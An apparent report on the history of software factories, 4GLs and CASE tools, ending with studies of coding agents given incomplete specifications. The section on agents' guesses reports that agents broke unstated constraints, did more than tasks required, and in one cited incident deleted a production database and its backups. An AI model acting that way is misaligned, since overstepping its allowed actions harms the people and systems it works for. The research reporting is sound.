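Toshiba's factory, which opened at Fuchu near Tokyo in 1977, wrote control software for power stations, steel mills and other industrial plants. It took reuse further than the other factories. *'Systematic' Versus 'Accidental' Reuse in Japanese Software Factories* (Cusumano, 1991) describes the practices behind this, almost none of which SDC had used. At the start of a project, the manager agreed to a productivity target that the team could meet only by reusing designs or code. Programmers had to add a certain number of parts to a library, and their superiors assessed them on how much they reused. The company gave awards for parts that other people found useful. A separate department checked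 each new part and its documentation before it went into the library.

The table shows output per person at Toshiba, converted to equivalent lines of assembler, a language close to machine instructions. The last column excludes reused lines.

| Year | Lines per person per month | Share reused | New lines per person per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1,390 | no data | no data |
| 1979 | 1,988 | 13% | 1,730 |
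| 1982 | 2,595 | 26% | 1,920 |
| 1983 | 2,763 | 41% | 1,630 |
| 1985 | 3,130 | 48% | 1,630 |

Output at Toshiba more than doubled between 1976 and 1985. After 1979 the whole increase came from reuse, and people wrote slightly less new code per month in 1985 than in 1979, partly because they spent time reading old parts and preparing new ones for the library. Reuse can't explain all of the increase before 1979, because by then new code alone exceeded the total for 1976. The cause may have been the tools, the training, the standard procedures, or just a change in how Toshiba counted. Serious faults fell from between 7 and 20 per thousand lines to 0.2 or fewer.

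Toshiba's own studies found that reuse clearly raised productivity only if about 80 per cent of a module stayed unchanged. Between 20 and 80 per cent it made no noticeable difference, and below 20 per cent it lowered productivity. Hitachi and Fujitsu reported similar results. Adapting a module that almost fits can take more work than it saves, because the programmer has to understand all of it before changing any of it. The threshold may well be lower for agents, which read code much faster than people do, but whoever reviews the adapted module still has to understand it.

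In 1976, NEC began trying to bring the software operations at its many sites and subsidiaries under common standards. This took several years of trial and error because each division needed room to adapt the standards to its own products. NEC then put most of its effort into quality, having noticed that programmers who made fewer mistakes also spent less time fixing them. It set up small groups of employees to discuss defects, as its manufacturing departments did. In the software that controlled data transmission, defects fell from 1.37 to 0.41 per thousand lines. NEC's central research laboratory was less successful. Some of its researchers had become too academic for the product divisions, and NEC moved them elsewhere in 1987.

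### Fujitsu's change of plan

Fujitsu ran into the same trouble as SDC but kept its factory. In 1977 it assigned about 100 people to convert existing programs to run on new Fujitsu machines. This went well, so the company added another 200 people and asked them to write new programs as well, from requirements that systems engineers had prepared elsewhere.

The new work was much harder to separate in this way. Many projects needed frequent contact with the customer or close knowledge of unusual requirements, and some customers would not let confidential information leave their premises. Fujitsu responded by letting the factory's staff do the detailed design and eventually, on some projects, design the whole system. Better tools and a growing stock of reusable parts helped by allowing less experienced programmers to build complete systems on their own. Hitachi also put systems engineers and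 programmers together when it opened a second factory for business applications in 1985.

By the end of the 1980s, Fujitsu's factory handled about 75 per cent of the company's conversion work but only about 20 per cent of the new applications in its systems engineering group. A converted program should do what the old one did, but only the customer may know what a new application should do. If the pattern holds for agents, they should be able to take over whole conversion projects well before they can take over new applications from a written specification, including in the factories that some teams now run with agents. Fujitsu's split also had other causes, such as customers' concerns about confidentiality, so it supports this prediction but doesn't prove it.

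### Why factories suited Japan better

*Shifting Economies* (Cusumano, 1991) offers an explanation based mostly on the market. Japanese customers preferred custom programs to standard packages, but the programs they ordered were often very similar, with estimates of the overlap as high as 90 per cent. Programmers were scarce, so it was worthwhile to save their time. The manufacturers also tended to follow American product standards and concentrate on making software more cheaply and reliably, so they rarely had to invent a new kind of product.

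At one point SDC was building a police system, an air-defence system, a system for receiving data from spacecraft or other remote equipment, and a system for classifying intelligence, all on different machines. Japanese manufacturers mostly wrote software for their own computers, so they could use the same tools and parts from one project to the next. Munson thought he could have made a "spectacular success" of his factory with such uniform equipment.

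Common hardware matters less today, but the advantage of a narrow product line has probably lasted better. Even at Toshiba, only about 10 per cent of delivered software was reused across departments. An engineer who had worked on several nuclear power stations knew the parts in that department's library and could usually tell which suited the next station, but would have been much less help at a steel mill. The nuclear department also had a language in which engineers filled in menus and tables and a compiler produced the program, but it was useful for little besides nuclear power stations.

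This was the same kind of coverage limit that later held back 4GLs. Agents have a much wider range, since they can work on software for a power station and a shop on the same day. But they may still do better in a company that repeatedly builds similar systems, because many decisions about a new system can be carried over from the old ones.

### How impressive were the numbers?

Nearly all these figures come from the companies themselves. No company randomly assigned similar projects to a factory or to ordinary teams, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would have happened anyway as tools and programmers got better. The companies also chose what to publish. When Cusumano wrote in 1991, Toshiba had released no data for the years after 1985, and SDC never published data on any of its factory projects.

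Counting lines also distorts comparisons, because a reused line counts as much as a new one and writing a long program looks more productive than writing a short one that does the same job. Toshiba reported 3,130 lines a month, against the 300 or so commonly quoted for American programmers on similar work, but its lines were equivalent to only about 1,000 lines of Fortran, a more compact language. Without the reused code the figure drops to around 500, and after an adjustment for some 70 hours of overtime a month, to about 370. These adjustments remove most of the apparent tenfold advantage, although leaving out all the reused code is not quite fair, since people spent time making it reusable.

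*A Quantitative Analysis of U.S. and Japanese Software-Engineering Practice and Performance* (Cusumano and Kemerer, 1989) compared 24 American and 16 Japanese projects, with all code converted to equivalent lines of Fortran. The Japanese projects produced 58 to 71 per cent more code per person, depending on the type of average, and had a quarter to a half as many failures in their first year of use. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with so few projects, a productivity gap that large could easily have arisen by chance. Managers also chose which projects to report, and presumably left out their worst ones.

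The study did not compare factories with ordinary teams, so even a clear result would have been about Japan rather than factories. The study's most relevant finding is that Japanese projects spent a significantly larger share of their time on design and a smaller share on coding. Projects that reused more code were also more productive, although this is partly true by definition when reused lines count as output.

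The histories are fairly good evidence that reuse saved a lot of work in narrow fields, because the explanation is plausible and several companies found the same thing. They are much weaker evidence of how large the savings were, or of whether a company needed a factory to get them.

### What became of them

The Japanese factories did not collapse as SDC's had. By 1991 Hitachi's two sites had about 11,000 people between them, including staff from subsidiaries and subcontractors. *Effectiveness of an Integrated CASE Tool for Productivity and Quality* (Tsuda, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2006) draws on data from the 1980s to the 2000s about EAGLE, a Hitachi tool that built business programs from reusable outlines and components.

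Fujitsu went back to separating design from "manufacture" in the 2000s, this time with programmers abroad (Watanabe 2010, *Software Development Industrialization by Process-Centered Style*). In its 2017 financial year, it started what it called "global software factory activities". A year later, Hitachi began a company-wide project to fundamentally change how it developed software. Both companies were evidently still looking for a better method half a century after the first factory opened.

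Cusumano (1987), in *The "Software Factory" Reconsidered*, warned that Japanese firms were well ahead of most American competitors in disciplined software production, and that the American lead in software might not be safe. But *Soft Policies and Hard Competition* recounts that Japan did not develop a world-class independent software industry. Demand for custom programs had given the factories a lot of similar work, but it also split the market into small pieces, as did the variety of operating systems. Foreign companies could sell one product to many more users and spread its cost among them, so even a factory that halved the cost of a custom program would struggle to compete with a package sold to thousands of customers.

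In Germany, Herzwurm, Mellis and Schmolling's *Software Factory* blamed the idea's poor reputation on the gap between expectations and results, particularly for the version that aimed at automation. It noted that people still wanted to control software development as one controls a factory. SDC was still using its manual in 1987, nine years after the last project left Santa Monica. By then, the company's work on standards for the US Department of Defense had spread many of the manual's procedures to other contractors.

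## Measurements and surveys of 4GLs and CASE tools

Vendors had promised that 4GLs would let programmers build complex applications ten times as fast, according to the technology news site Tech Monitor. In the late 1980s, several researchers compared 4GLs with COBOL by writing the same program in both. No company ran the equivalent test on its software factory, which would have meant building a whole system twice.

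### The same program in COBOL and in a 4GL

Misra and Jalics (1988), in *Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development*, built the same application in COBOL and in two 4GL products, dBase III and PC/Focus. The 4GL versions were 29 to 39 per cent shorter than the COBOL version. Development took about 15 per cent less time in dBase III than in COBOL, but nearly twice as long in PC/Focus as in COBOL. The COBOL program ran at least 15 times faster than the 4GL versions.

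Two 4GLs gave opposite results on the same task, so an average across 4GLs would mean little. Some of the difference may also be due to the programmers' experience, since someone who knows COBOL well and Focus badly will be slow in Focus.

Matos and Jalics's *An experimental analysis of the performance of fourth generation tools on PCs* focused on running speed. It compared several 4GL tools with equivalent COBOL programs on thirteen standard database operations, such as looking up and updating records. The 4GL versions were more than ten times shorter. Some ran up to six times faster than COBOL and others up to four times slower.

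4GLs shortened these operations more than tenfold but the whole application by only about a third. A coverage limit would explain the difference. The thirteen operations were the kind of work that the designers of 4GLs had built in, like Gray's three-line customer list. A whole application also contains its own rules, like the online shop's rules for refunds. This is only an inference, because the two experiments may have differed in other ways too.

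The largest saving in effort comes from a real project. In *Estimating size and effort in fourth-generation development*, Verner and Tate (1988) recommended a 4GL for a correspondence school with many types of students. They doubted the "massive productivity gains" claimed for 4GLs, so they recorded the effort for each stage. The 4GL needed a quarter to a fifth of the effort of COBOL. Presumably nobody also built the system in COBOL, so the comparison probably depends on an estimate of the COBOL effort. A school's records are also nearly ideal for a 4GL, because most of the work is storing, finding and printing them.

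### Counting what a 4GL team produces

Experiments on single programs can't show what happened in ordinary companies. The London consultancy Butler Cox had better data on that, because clients of its productivity programme submitted figures on their finished projects. Its consultants Kevan Jones (1989) and Chris Woodward (1989) analysed these figures in *Making Effective Use of Modern Development Tools* and *Trends in Systems Development Among PEP Members*, respectively.

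Their main measure of productivity was

P = size / ((effort/B)^(1/3) × time^(4/3))

where size is the number of lines of code, effort is in person-years, time is in years, and B is a correction for the size of the project. This formula works badly for 4GLs. Suppose a 4GL lets a team write a program in a third of the lines, with half the effort, in the same number of months. If B stays the same, P falls to (1/3) / (1/2)^(1/3), or about 42 per cent of its old value. The team has halved its effort, and its measured productivity has dropped by more than half.

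Butler Cox converted P into an index on which a difference of one point, near the average of 15, corresponds to about 30 per cent of the effort. Projects that mostly used older languages such as COBOL averaged 15.4. Those that mostly used 4GLs or application generators (tools that produce programs from screens the developer lays out) averaged 14.6. Jones used industry averages to convert the second group's code into the number of COBOL lines that would do the same job, which raised their score to 19.4. Their advantage over the older languages appears only after this conversion, so it depends on whether the industry averages suited these projects.

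Woodward also counted function points, which measure what a program does for its users, such as the inputs it accepts and the reports it produces. This measure is fairer to short programs. Among both small and medium-sized projects, those with a lot of 4GL code delivered about three times as many function points per month of work as those with little.

This is probably the best evidence that 4GLs saved effort in ordinary companies, but it is only a correlation. Nobody assigned projects to languages at random, and companies presumably chose 4GLs for jobs that suited them. The gains were also uneven. Jones found that only 20 per cent of the organisations consistently achieved high scores with these tools, and that how long they had used a tool did not directly account for the differences.

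### Why a threefold gain changed so little

In Woodward's data, 4GLs accounted for only 10 per cent of the code but as much as 30 per cent of what the programs did. If 30 per cent of a company's work goes three times faster and the rest stays the same, the speed-up formula from the theoretical arguments gives an overall speed-up of 1 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 1.25. Even if the 4GL work had taken no time, the speed-up would have been only 1.43.

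Companies didn't write everything in 4GLs partly because of the code they already had. The proportion of 4GL code did not change significantly over the period. Woodward attributed this to the need to maintain existing programs in COBOL and similar languages, which offset the gains on new ones. Few projects used a 4GL alone, and many mixed it with COBOL.

The other reason was the coverage limit. Jones pointed out that each newer tool suited particular types of application, whereas COBOL suited most. Members reported consistent success with decision-support systems, which mostly retrieve and summarise data for managers. Their success varied widely with transaction processing, such as taking orders and payments, which took up 75 per cent of their development effort. These were the members' own impressions, but they fit the experiments.

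The best-known description of the coverage limit is vaguer. According to Tech Monitor, Rogers, of the British software firm MF Systems, told a conference that many 4GLs helped with the easy 80 per cent of programming tasks but not the complex 20 per cent. Developers could write the hard parts in a language like C, but Rogers thought they then lost most of a 4GL's benefits, including fast development and easy maintenance.

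The figures of 80 and 20 are a speaker's rule of thumb, and even if they are right, they are shares of tasks, not hours. If the easy 80 per cent of tasks took only half the total time, a tool that did them ten times faster would speed up the whole job by a factor of about 1.8 (1 / (0.5 + 0.05)).

The market research firm INPUT subtitled its mid-1980s report *Fourth Generation Languages Update* "Potential Unrealized". That seems a fair summary of the measurements too. 4GLs were very good at part of the work, but that part was too small to make programmers redundant.

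### CASE tools on 57 finished projects

Early evidence on CASE came largely from opinion surveys. Lempp and Lauber's 1988 survey of users reported higher costs for requirements and design, lower costs for coding and testing, and a net saving of 9 per cent. In a survey by Myers, users and managers put the average gain at about 10 per cent, with a maximum of 25. Iivari (1995) observed that existing research on the effectiveness of CASE rested entirely on such subjective data. People who have just persuaded their company to buy an expensive tool may be biased in judging it.

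*The effective use of automated application development tools* (Guinan, Cooprider and Sawyer, 1997) is a much better study. It followed more than 100 projects over four years at 22 sites of 15 large companies in the United States and Canada. All were business applications that managers expected to take 12 to 18 months. The results come from the 57 projects that the companies completed and put into use.

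The researchers visited the sites every quarter, surveyed the developers at three stages, and counted each project's function points themselves. They judged the projects on four measures:

- labour cost per function point
- schedule slippage, meaning how far the project overran its planned duration
- ratings of effectiveness by managers with a stake in the project
- satisfaction among users four to six months after delivery

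On its own, CASE tool use had no significant effect on labour cost or user satisfaction. Projects that used tools more for coding and testing overran their schedules by more, and this tool use accounted for about a fifth of the variation in overruns. Tool use also accounted for more than half of the variation in the managers' ratings.

The overruns do not necessarily mean that the tools slowed anyone down, because an overrun also depends on the planned schedule. A project that takes six months is 50 per cent late if it was planned for four. Guinan and colleagues suspected that developers had expected too much of the tools and set their deadlines too short. The labour costs support this, since a tool that wasted people's time should have raised the cost of each function point.

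### The claim of a 50 per cent improvement

The study's introduction describes a "50 percent performance improvement" among teams that made heavy use of both CASE tools and structured methods, which are systematic techniques for analysing and designing programs. The detailed findings contain no such improvement. They show that three measures, two of tool use and one of structured methods, explained 51 per cent of the *variance* in managers' ratings among these teams.

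Variance explained measures how well one thing predicts another, and it can be high even when the effect is small. If every team scored between 5.0 and 5.2 out of 7, and the heavier users of CASE were nearly always closer to 5.2, tool use would explain most of the variance but make little difference to the scores. The results don't show that the heavier users performed 50% better than the others.

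The same three measures explained 58 per cent of the variance in schedule slippage, but greater use of tools and methods went with longer overruns. The combination made no significant difference to labour cost or user satisfaction.

Guinan and colleagues also had slippage figures for only 29 projects, and only some of those would have belonged to the heavy users. They tested eight measures of tool use as possible predictors. With 15 projects, eight measures unrelated to slippage would on average explain 8/14, or 57 per cent, of its variance by chance. If they chose their three measures after seeing the results, some of the fit is probably luck.

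Teams trained only in the CASE tool satisfied their users more but had larger overruns. Among teams that also had general training in development methods and project management, greater use of the tools went with smaller overruns. Training in a tool lasted less than two days on average, and often took place months before the team began using it. Teams that coordinated well used CASE less than other teams, as did teams with better design documents.

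Teams also used the tools less in coding than in design. Vendors had led people to expect the opposite, since the tools were supposed to generate code directly from the drawings. Many teams evidently used CASE to draw a system and then wrote much of the code in the usual way.

The results cover only finished projects, so they can't show whether CASE affected the chance of finishing. A bias against the tools seems unlikely, because IBM, which had its own CASE strategy, helped pay for the study and published it in its journal.

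### Errors, and the one technique that worked

Woodward's database had 344 projects, about 85 per cent of them British and the rest from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Projects that used software tools generally scored nearly one point lower on the productivity index than those that did not, equivalent to nearly 30 per cent more effort. Projects with data dictionaries, which centrally define an organisation's data, had about 40 per cent more errors than other projects of their size. Even those with testing tools had 10 per cent more errors in their first month of operation.

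This does not show that testing tools cause errors. Managers may have bought them for the systems they were most worried about, and a team that tests more thoroughly will record more errors before delivery. Some of the groups were also very small or unbalanced. About 7 per cent of projects used analyst workbenches, the closest thing to CASE in the list, and Woodward had error figures for the first month on only a quarter of those, or about six projects. One organisation carried out nearly half of the projects that used programmer workbenches. A Butler Cox manager told Tech Monitor that he blamed how people used the tools rather than the tools themselves, but Woodward thought that some of the tools were also at fault.

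Screen painters, which generate the code for a screen from a layout that the developer draws, were one of two notable exceptions. Projects that used them needed 25 to 40 per cent less effort than projects that didn't. Building screens was a narrow job that came up constantly, and 4GLs also did well at this kind of work.

The second exception was the formal walkthrough, which uses no software. Colleagues read through a piece of work together and look for faults. Projects that held walkthroughs had 35 per cent fewer errors in integration and system testing and 10 per cent fewer in the first month of operation, and their productivity was slightly better than average. In this data at least, walkthroughs did more for quality than any of the tools meant to improve it. Careful teams may be more likely to hold walkthroughs, so walkthroughs may not account for the whole difference. But careful teams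 presumably bought tools as well, and most of the tools show no such benefit.

### Tools that nobody used

Another, simpler reason for the disappointment with CASE was that many of the tools went unused. *How the learning curve affects CASE tool adoption* (Chris Kemerer, 1992) cites a study which found that, one year after introduction, 70 per cent of CASE tools and techniques were never used, 25 per cent were used by only one group, and 5 per cent were widely used but not to capacity. It also reports that only 24 per cent of 63 leading organisations surveyed used CASE at all, and that one organisation left 80 to 90 per cent of the packages it had bought unused.

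American surveys showed the same gap between buying and using. Howard and Rai (1993), in *Promise and problems*, contacted 2,740 departments and found that companies had bought CASE tools very widely but rarely put them into everyday use. Diagramming aids were the most popular part. Companies' purchases, and the plans they had reported to Butler Cox in 1988, were evidently a poor guide to what programmers would do.

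Kemerer thought companies were misreading the learning curve. In its usual form, the cost of the nth project with a new tool is

c(n) = c(1) × n^(−b)

so that every doubling of experience cuts the cost by the same percentage. Suppose a CASE tool makes the first project 20 per cent dearer than before, and costs then fall by 10 per cent with each doubling. The second project is still 8 per cent dearer, the third about 1.5 per cent dearer, and the fourth 3 per cent cheaper. The company doesn't recover its early losses until the eighth. If it judges the tool on a single pilot project, it will reject a tool that would have paid for itself.

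These numbers are only an illustration, but the argument is plausible and has some support from projects at Texas Instruments and Electronic Data Systems, where more experience with integrated CASE tools was associated with significantly higher productivity. But Woodward found that teams with more than three years' experience of software aids scored lower than teams with one to three years. A learning curve can also be used to excuse a poor tool, because nobody can refute that explanation until several projects later.

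Rai and Patnayakuni surveyed 2,700 American departments to find out which ones adopted CASE. They received 405 usable replies, quite possibly from the same mailing that Howard and Rai described. Departments with training available, someone who championed the tools, and staff who moved between jobs were more likely to adopt CASE. Support from top management made no difference at this stage. Poor performance didn't lead directly to adoption either, so the departments that most needed help were not necessarily the ones that tried CASE. About 85 per cent of departments didn't send a usable reply, and those with no interest in CASE were probably the least likely to reply.

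*Non-use phenomenon of CASE tools* attributed the non-use of these tools in Malaysia mainly to users, managers and vendors, and less to technical faults. *Agilité de développement des SI informatisés et outils MDE* (2018), a paper on teaching system design, repeats two explanations from 1996 for the later disappearance of CASE: the market grew too slowly, and people were too slow to learn the tools.

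People may leave a tool unused because it doesn't help them, although this is often called resistance. Guinan and colleagues suggested both explanations. Some developers were tired of the hype and avoided CASE even when they expected it to improve their work. Others may have found the tools inadequate, particularly for teamwork, since most were designed for one person. The surveys counted unused tools without establishing how many would have been useful.

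### The Pentagon's order for CASE

The US Department of Defense planned to standardise on CASE before it was known whether the tools worked. Its I-CASE programme was to supply one integrated set of tools for all the information systems the department developed itself, under a contract that could be worth over a billion dollars. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, objected in *Defense Is Not Ready to Implement I-CASE Departmentwide* (1993). The report found little evidence that CASE improved quality or productivity, and noted that vendors had not yet published a controlled study to support their claims.

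The report also cites an estimate by industry experts that CASE failed in 80 per cent of the organisations that introduced it. The auditors took this figure from one of the department's own briefings and didn't explain how the experts arrived at it or what they counted as failure, so the estimate is much weaker evidence than the lack of controlled studies.

The department replied that the literature documented many gains. The auditors answered that nobody had shown consistent improvements, and they rightly distinguished this from saying that CASE could never help. They also found that the department's 28 planned pilot projects were meant to promote I-CASE rather than test it, because the department expected it to work, according to one official.

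In May 1993 the department agreed to limit purchases to the pilots for the time being. Logicon won the contract the following year, but by December 1995 the department had given up on a compulsory standard, according to GCN's *Defense drops bomb on lofty I-CASE plan* (1995). The tools were expensive, and programmers wanted to choose their own and run them on their own machines. Vendors had to integrate each product with Logicon's system before they could sell it under the contract. That work had gone on for nearly a year for Texas Instruments' Information Engineering Facility, which many of the department's programmers already used.

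I-CASE is good evidence that a large organisation could not impose one set of tools on thousands of programmers, but the programme collapsed before most of them had tried the tools, so it is weak evidence about whether the tools worked.

### Model-driven development

Whittle, Hutchinson and Rouncefield later asked similar questions about model-driven development, surveying 450 practitioners and interviewing 22 more for *The State of Practice in Model-Driven Engineering* (2014). They found that developers rarely generated whole systems from models and more often used them for key parts. The companies that succeeded had mostly built or adopted small languages for their own field instead of relying on a general-purpose diagram language. Greenfield and Short had recommended this ten years earlier, and it resembles the menus and tables that worked for Toshiba's nuclear engineers. But the evidence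 again comes from users' own accounts, and people who had given up on models were probably less likely to take part.

### Which explanations the figures support

| Source | Design | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misra and Jalics | One application in COBOL and two 4GLs | Code 29–39% shorter; development from 15% quicker to 90% slower | A single application |
| Matos and Jalics | Thirteen database operations | Code over 10 times shorter; running speed from 6 times faster to 4 times slower | Only tasks that suit 4GLs |
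| Verner and Tate | One school system | A quarter to a fifth of the effort of COBOL | Probably no second system for comparison |
| Kevan Jones | Clients' project data | Index of 14.6 against 15.4 before conversion to COBOL lines, 19.4 after | Depends on the conversion |
| Woodward, on 4GLs | 344 projects | About 3 times the function points per month | Companies chose where to use 4GLs |
| Woodward, on tools | Same projects | Nearly one index point lower with tools | Harder projects may have used more tools |
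| Guinan and colleagues | 57 completed projects | No significant effect on labour cost; longer overruns | Few projects; unfinished ones left out |
| Kemerer | Figures from earlier surveys | 70% of tools never used after a year | Counts use, not benefit |
| GAO | Review of documents and interviews | Little evidence of consistent gains | The 80% failure rate is an estimate |

The coverage limit has the best support. Experiments, project data and users' impressions all point to large gains on standard database work and much smaller ones elsewhere. But nobody seems to have tested the limit directly by having one team use the same 4GL on a series of tasks, moving step by step from standard to unusual.

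The evidence that coding is a small share of the work is also fairly good. Lempp and Lauber's users put less effort into coding and more into design, and in the larger study CASE left labour costs unchanged. Organisations undoubtedly resisted the tools, but the motive is unclear because the surveys can't distinguish programmers who were stubborn from those who had good reasons to resist.

The evidence on specification ambiguity is thin. Woodward found lower productivity where requirements changed a lot during a project, but that would be expected with or without tools. Nobody tested whether a clearer specification made a CASE tool more useful. The closest result is that teams with better design documents used CASE less, which hardly suggests that vague specifications kept people from using it. Ambiguity may well have limited these tools, as Brooks and Parnas had argued, but the support for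 that claim is still theory and histories such as that of the Los Angeles police system.

These studies contain almost no evidence about the verification bottleneck. Woodward counted errors, but none of the studies measured whether code piled up faster than people could check it. Since 4GLs produced only a tenth of the code in his projects and CASE users often wrote programs by hand, there may never have been enough generated code for a pile-up. The absence of a bottleneck in the 1980s therefore offers little reassurance to teams whose agents write most of their code. The studies also did not measure drift between models and code.

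The burden of existing systems has better support than several of the six candidate causes, though it was not among them. A company with millions of lines of COBOL could use a 4GL only for peripheral work, however good the 4GL was. A coding agent can read and change the COBOL, so this obstacle should matter much less now. But this also means that agents will do much of their work in old systems, where the rules are often undocumented and a mistake can break something that has worked for twenty years.

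## Experiments on agents given unclear specifications

Researchers can easily test how much a clear specification helps a coding agent, a kind of test nobody ran for 4GLs or CASE tools. They can give an agent a task with all its details, give it the same task with some details removed, and compare the results. They can then let the agent ask questions and measure how much of the lost performance it recovers.

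### What one sentence leaves open

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki et al., 2026) distinguishes three defects in a specification: missing information, ambiguous requests, and contradictory information. A specification can also be mistaken, when it is clear and consistent but describes something the user doesn't want. "Customers can cancel an order before it ships" leaves an agent with decisions about all four kinds of defect.

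| Decision | Defect | Where the answer might be |
|---|---|---|
| Does an order "ship" when the first parcel leaves or the last? | Ambiguous | With the manager |
| Does the customer get the delivery charge back? | Missing | In the shop's terms, or with the manager |
| Do cancelled goods go back into stock at once? | Missing | In the existing code for returns |
| Can customers cancel engraved items, when the help page rules it out? | Contradictory | With whoever can overrule the help page |
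| Can customers cancel once the parcel is packed, when warehouse staff can no longer retrieve it? | Mistaken | With the warehouse staff |

An agent can resolve some unclear specifications by reading the existing code. If a shop's code already puts returned goods back into stock, the new feature should probably do the same. A mistaken rule is the hardest problem to catch, because nothing in its wording looks wrong and the shop's manager would confirm it if the agent asked.

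### Letting agents ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problem reports from Python projects on GitHub. A language model shortened each report, removing many code snippets and error messages. Agents attempted the full reports, the short reports, and the short reports with a simulated user who knew the full version. In the third setting, the prompt required agents to ask questions.

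Asking questions helped every model, raising success by up to 74 per cent over the short report alone. When it could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with full reports, while Llama 3.1 reached only 54 per cent of its own. Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked about four questions per problem, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, including some that it could have answered from the code.

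But agents often failed to ask questions unless pushed to. In a separate test, each agent received either a full or a short report and was told it could ask about anything unclear. Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44 per cent of the short reports, and the older Sonnet 3.5 asked nothing about 81 per cent. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, Sonnet 4 failed to ask about only 18 per cent of the short reports and asked needlessly about 3 per cent of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked any questions.

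These models are now old, and a report without its error messages is obviously incomplete. Trinh and colleagues tested gaps that are harder to spot, using 300 tasks, half of them coding and half database queries. Each task had three to five gaps that an agent usually discovers only while working. One query, for example, asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 per cent when it had just the task description. An agent that asked all its questions before opening any files would probably have missed most of the gaps.

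In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made agents ask all their questions before building anything. The tasks were adapted from 100 jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client, then builds the software without further help. It succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in each experiment.

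| Source and model | Gaps left open | Agent may ask | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| Li and colleagues, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |
| Trinh and colleagues, coding, GPT-5.4 | 5 or less | 1 | 67 |
| Trinh and colleagues, coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 or less | 5 | 85 |
| Trinh and colleagues, coding, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 or less | 9 | 69 |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 or less | 39 | 91 |

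Li and colleagues' results are much more encouraging, partly because they tested newer models, told them to clarify the critical details, and gave them a client who would answer broad questions. Trinh and colleagues' simulated human answered only questions aimed at a particular gap. They also chose tasks that agents could almost never pass by guessing and that required closing every gap. If an agent catches each gap with probability r, and the gaps are independent, its chance of catching all k is r^k. For four gaps and r = 0.35, roughly the rate for Opus 4.6 on coding tasks, that is 1.5 per cent. Even an agent that caught nine gaps in ten would catch all four only 66 per cent of the time. Opus did somewhat better than the formula implies, partly because each model had three attempts.

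The very low scores without any contact probably exaggerate the harm. Li and colleagues' tests expect particular commands and output formats, so an agent that couldn't ask about them may have built sensible software that the tests couldn't run.

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, completing 67 of the 100 jobs after asking the client questions. However, it had also helped to create the tasks and tests. Even when the client had fully explained requirements, agents later gave wrong answers on 3 to 6 per cent of them, depending on the model.

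Training can reduce a model's reluctance to ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3 32B, with rewards for useful questions and penalties for irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its coding.

### Guesses that look like success

An agent that guesses wrong about its goal often produces something visibly wrong, but a wrong guess about which actions it may take can go unnoticed. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the context (such as which data source to use), or the constraints on the agent's actions. It tested 20 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model's tools.

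Agents succeeded in 76.5 per cent of runs when given a complete specification. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when the specification omitted the goal and to 19.4 per cent when it omitted the context. When it omitted the constraints, agents still finished the work in 77.5 per cent of runs, but no run both finished it and kept to the constraints.

The zero is partly due to the experiment's design, since an agent can obey an unstated rule only by luck, caution or asking, and the researchers had made forbidden tools available. More worryingly, agents in three of the four harnesses asked questions in only about one unclear run in ten. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to the questions agents did ask would have raised success by 24 percentage points where the goal was missing, but by only 3 where the constraints were missing. At the shop, an agent might build a working cancellation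 page by giving it access to every customer's payment records, and the manager would see nothing wrong in a demonstration.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour when agents did maintenance on running systems, such as deleting old files or undoing a release. They worded each of 69 tasks in 32 ways, from fully explicit to very vague, and let agents act without confirmation. In 56 to 68 per cent of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Agents were barely more cautious when the wording placed the task on a shared or live system.

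Most of the wordings were deliberately vague, so these rates don't describe everyday use. The mistakes can still be serious. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, whose system was used by car-rental businesses that relied on it. An agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups.

### When the test is wrong

In most of these experiments, the researchers removed information themselves, so they knew what was missing. Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) instead studied 163 real requests as users had written them in *SWE-RPG*, and reconstructed an average of 4.5 unstated requirements per request. In one request, a user complained that a program stripped spaces when importing tab-separated files. The fix had to leave the import of comma-separated files unchanged, which the user hadn't mentioned.

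Agents solved 31.5 per cent of these tasks on average. In most of the 18 combinations of agent and model, runs failed most often because the agent did not work out the unstated requirements. These failures made up 24.5 to 46.0 per cent of all runs, compared with 7.4 to 37.4 per cent for coding errors.

Some of those failures may not have been the agents' fault. Zhou and colleagues inferred the unstated requirements from the developers' finished change and the discussion around it. If the developers had chosen one of two reasonable behaviours, an agent that chose the other could be counted as failing. Zhou and colleagues also attributed each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, which makes requirements look more important than coding.

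OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from 2026, gives an idea of how common such mismatches are. It covers SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public coding tasks that the company had recommended to other developers. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents then investigated each of these, with a researcher making the final judgment, while five software engineers separately reviewed the same task. The first method classed 200 tasks as broken and the engineers classed 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the whole set was broken and withdrew its recommendation. It found four main faults:

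- The tests demand a particular implementation that the description doesn't mention.
- The description leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes.
- The description points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests, which makes it a mistaken specification.

OpenAI said the faults arose because developers had written the task descriptions and tests for each other, often during long exchanges, and had never meant them to be used on their own.

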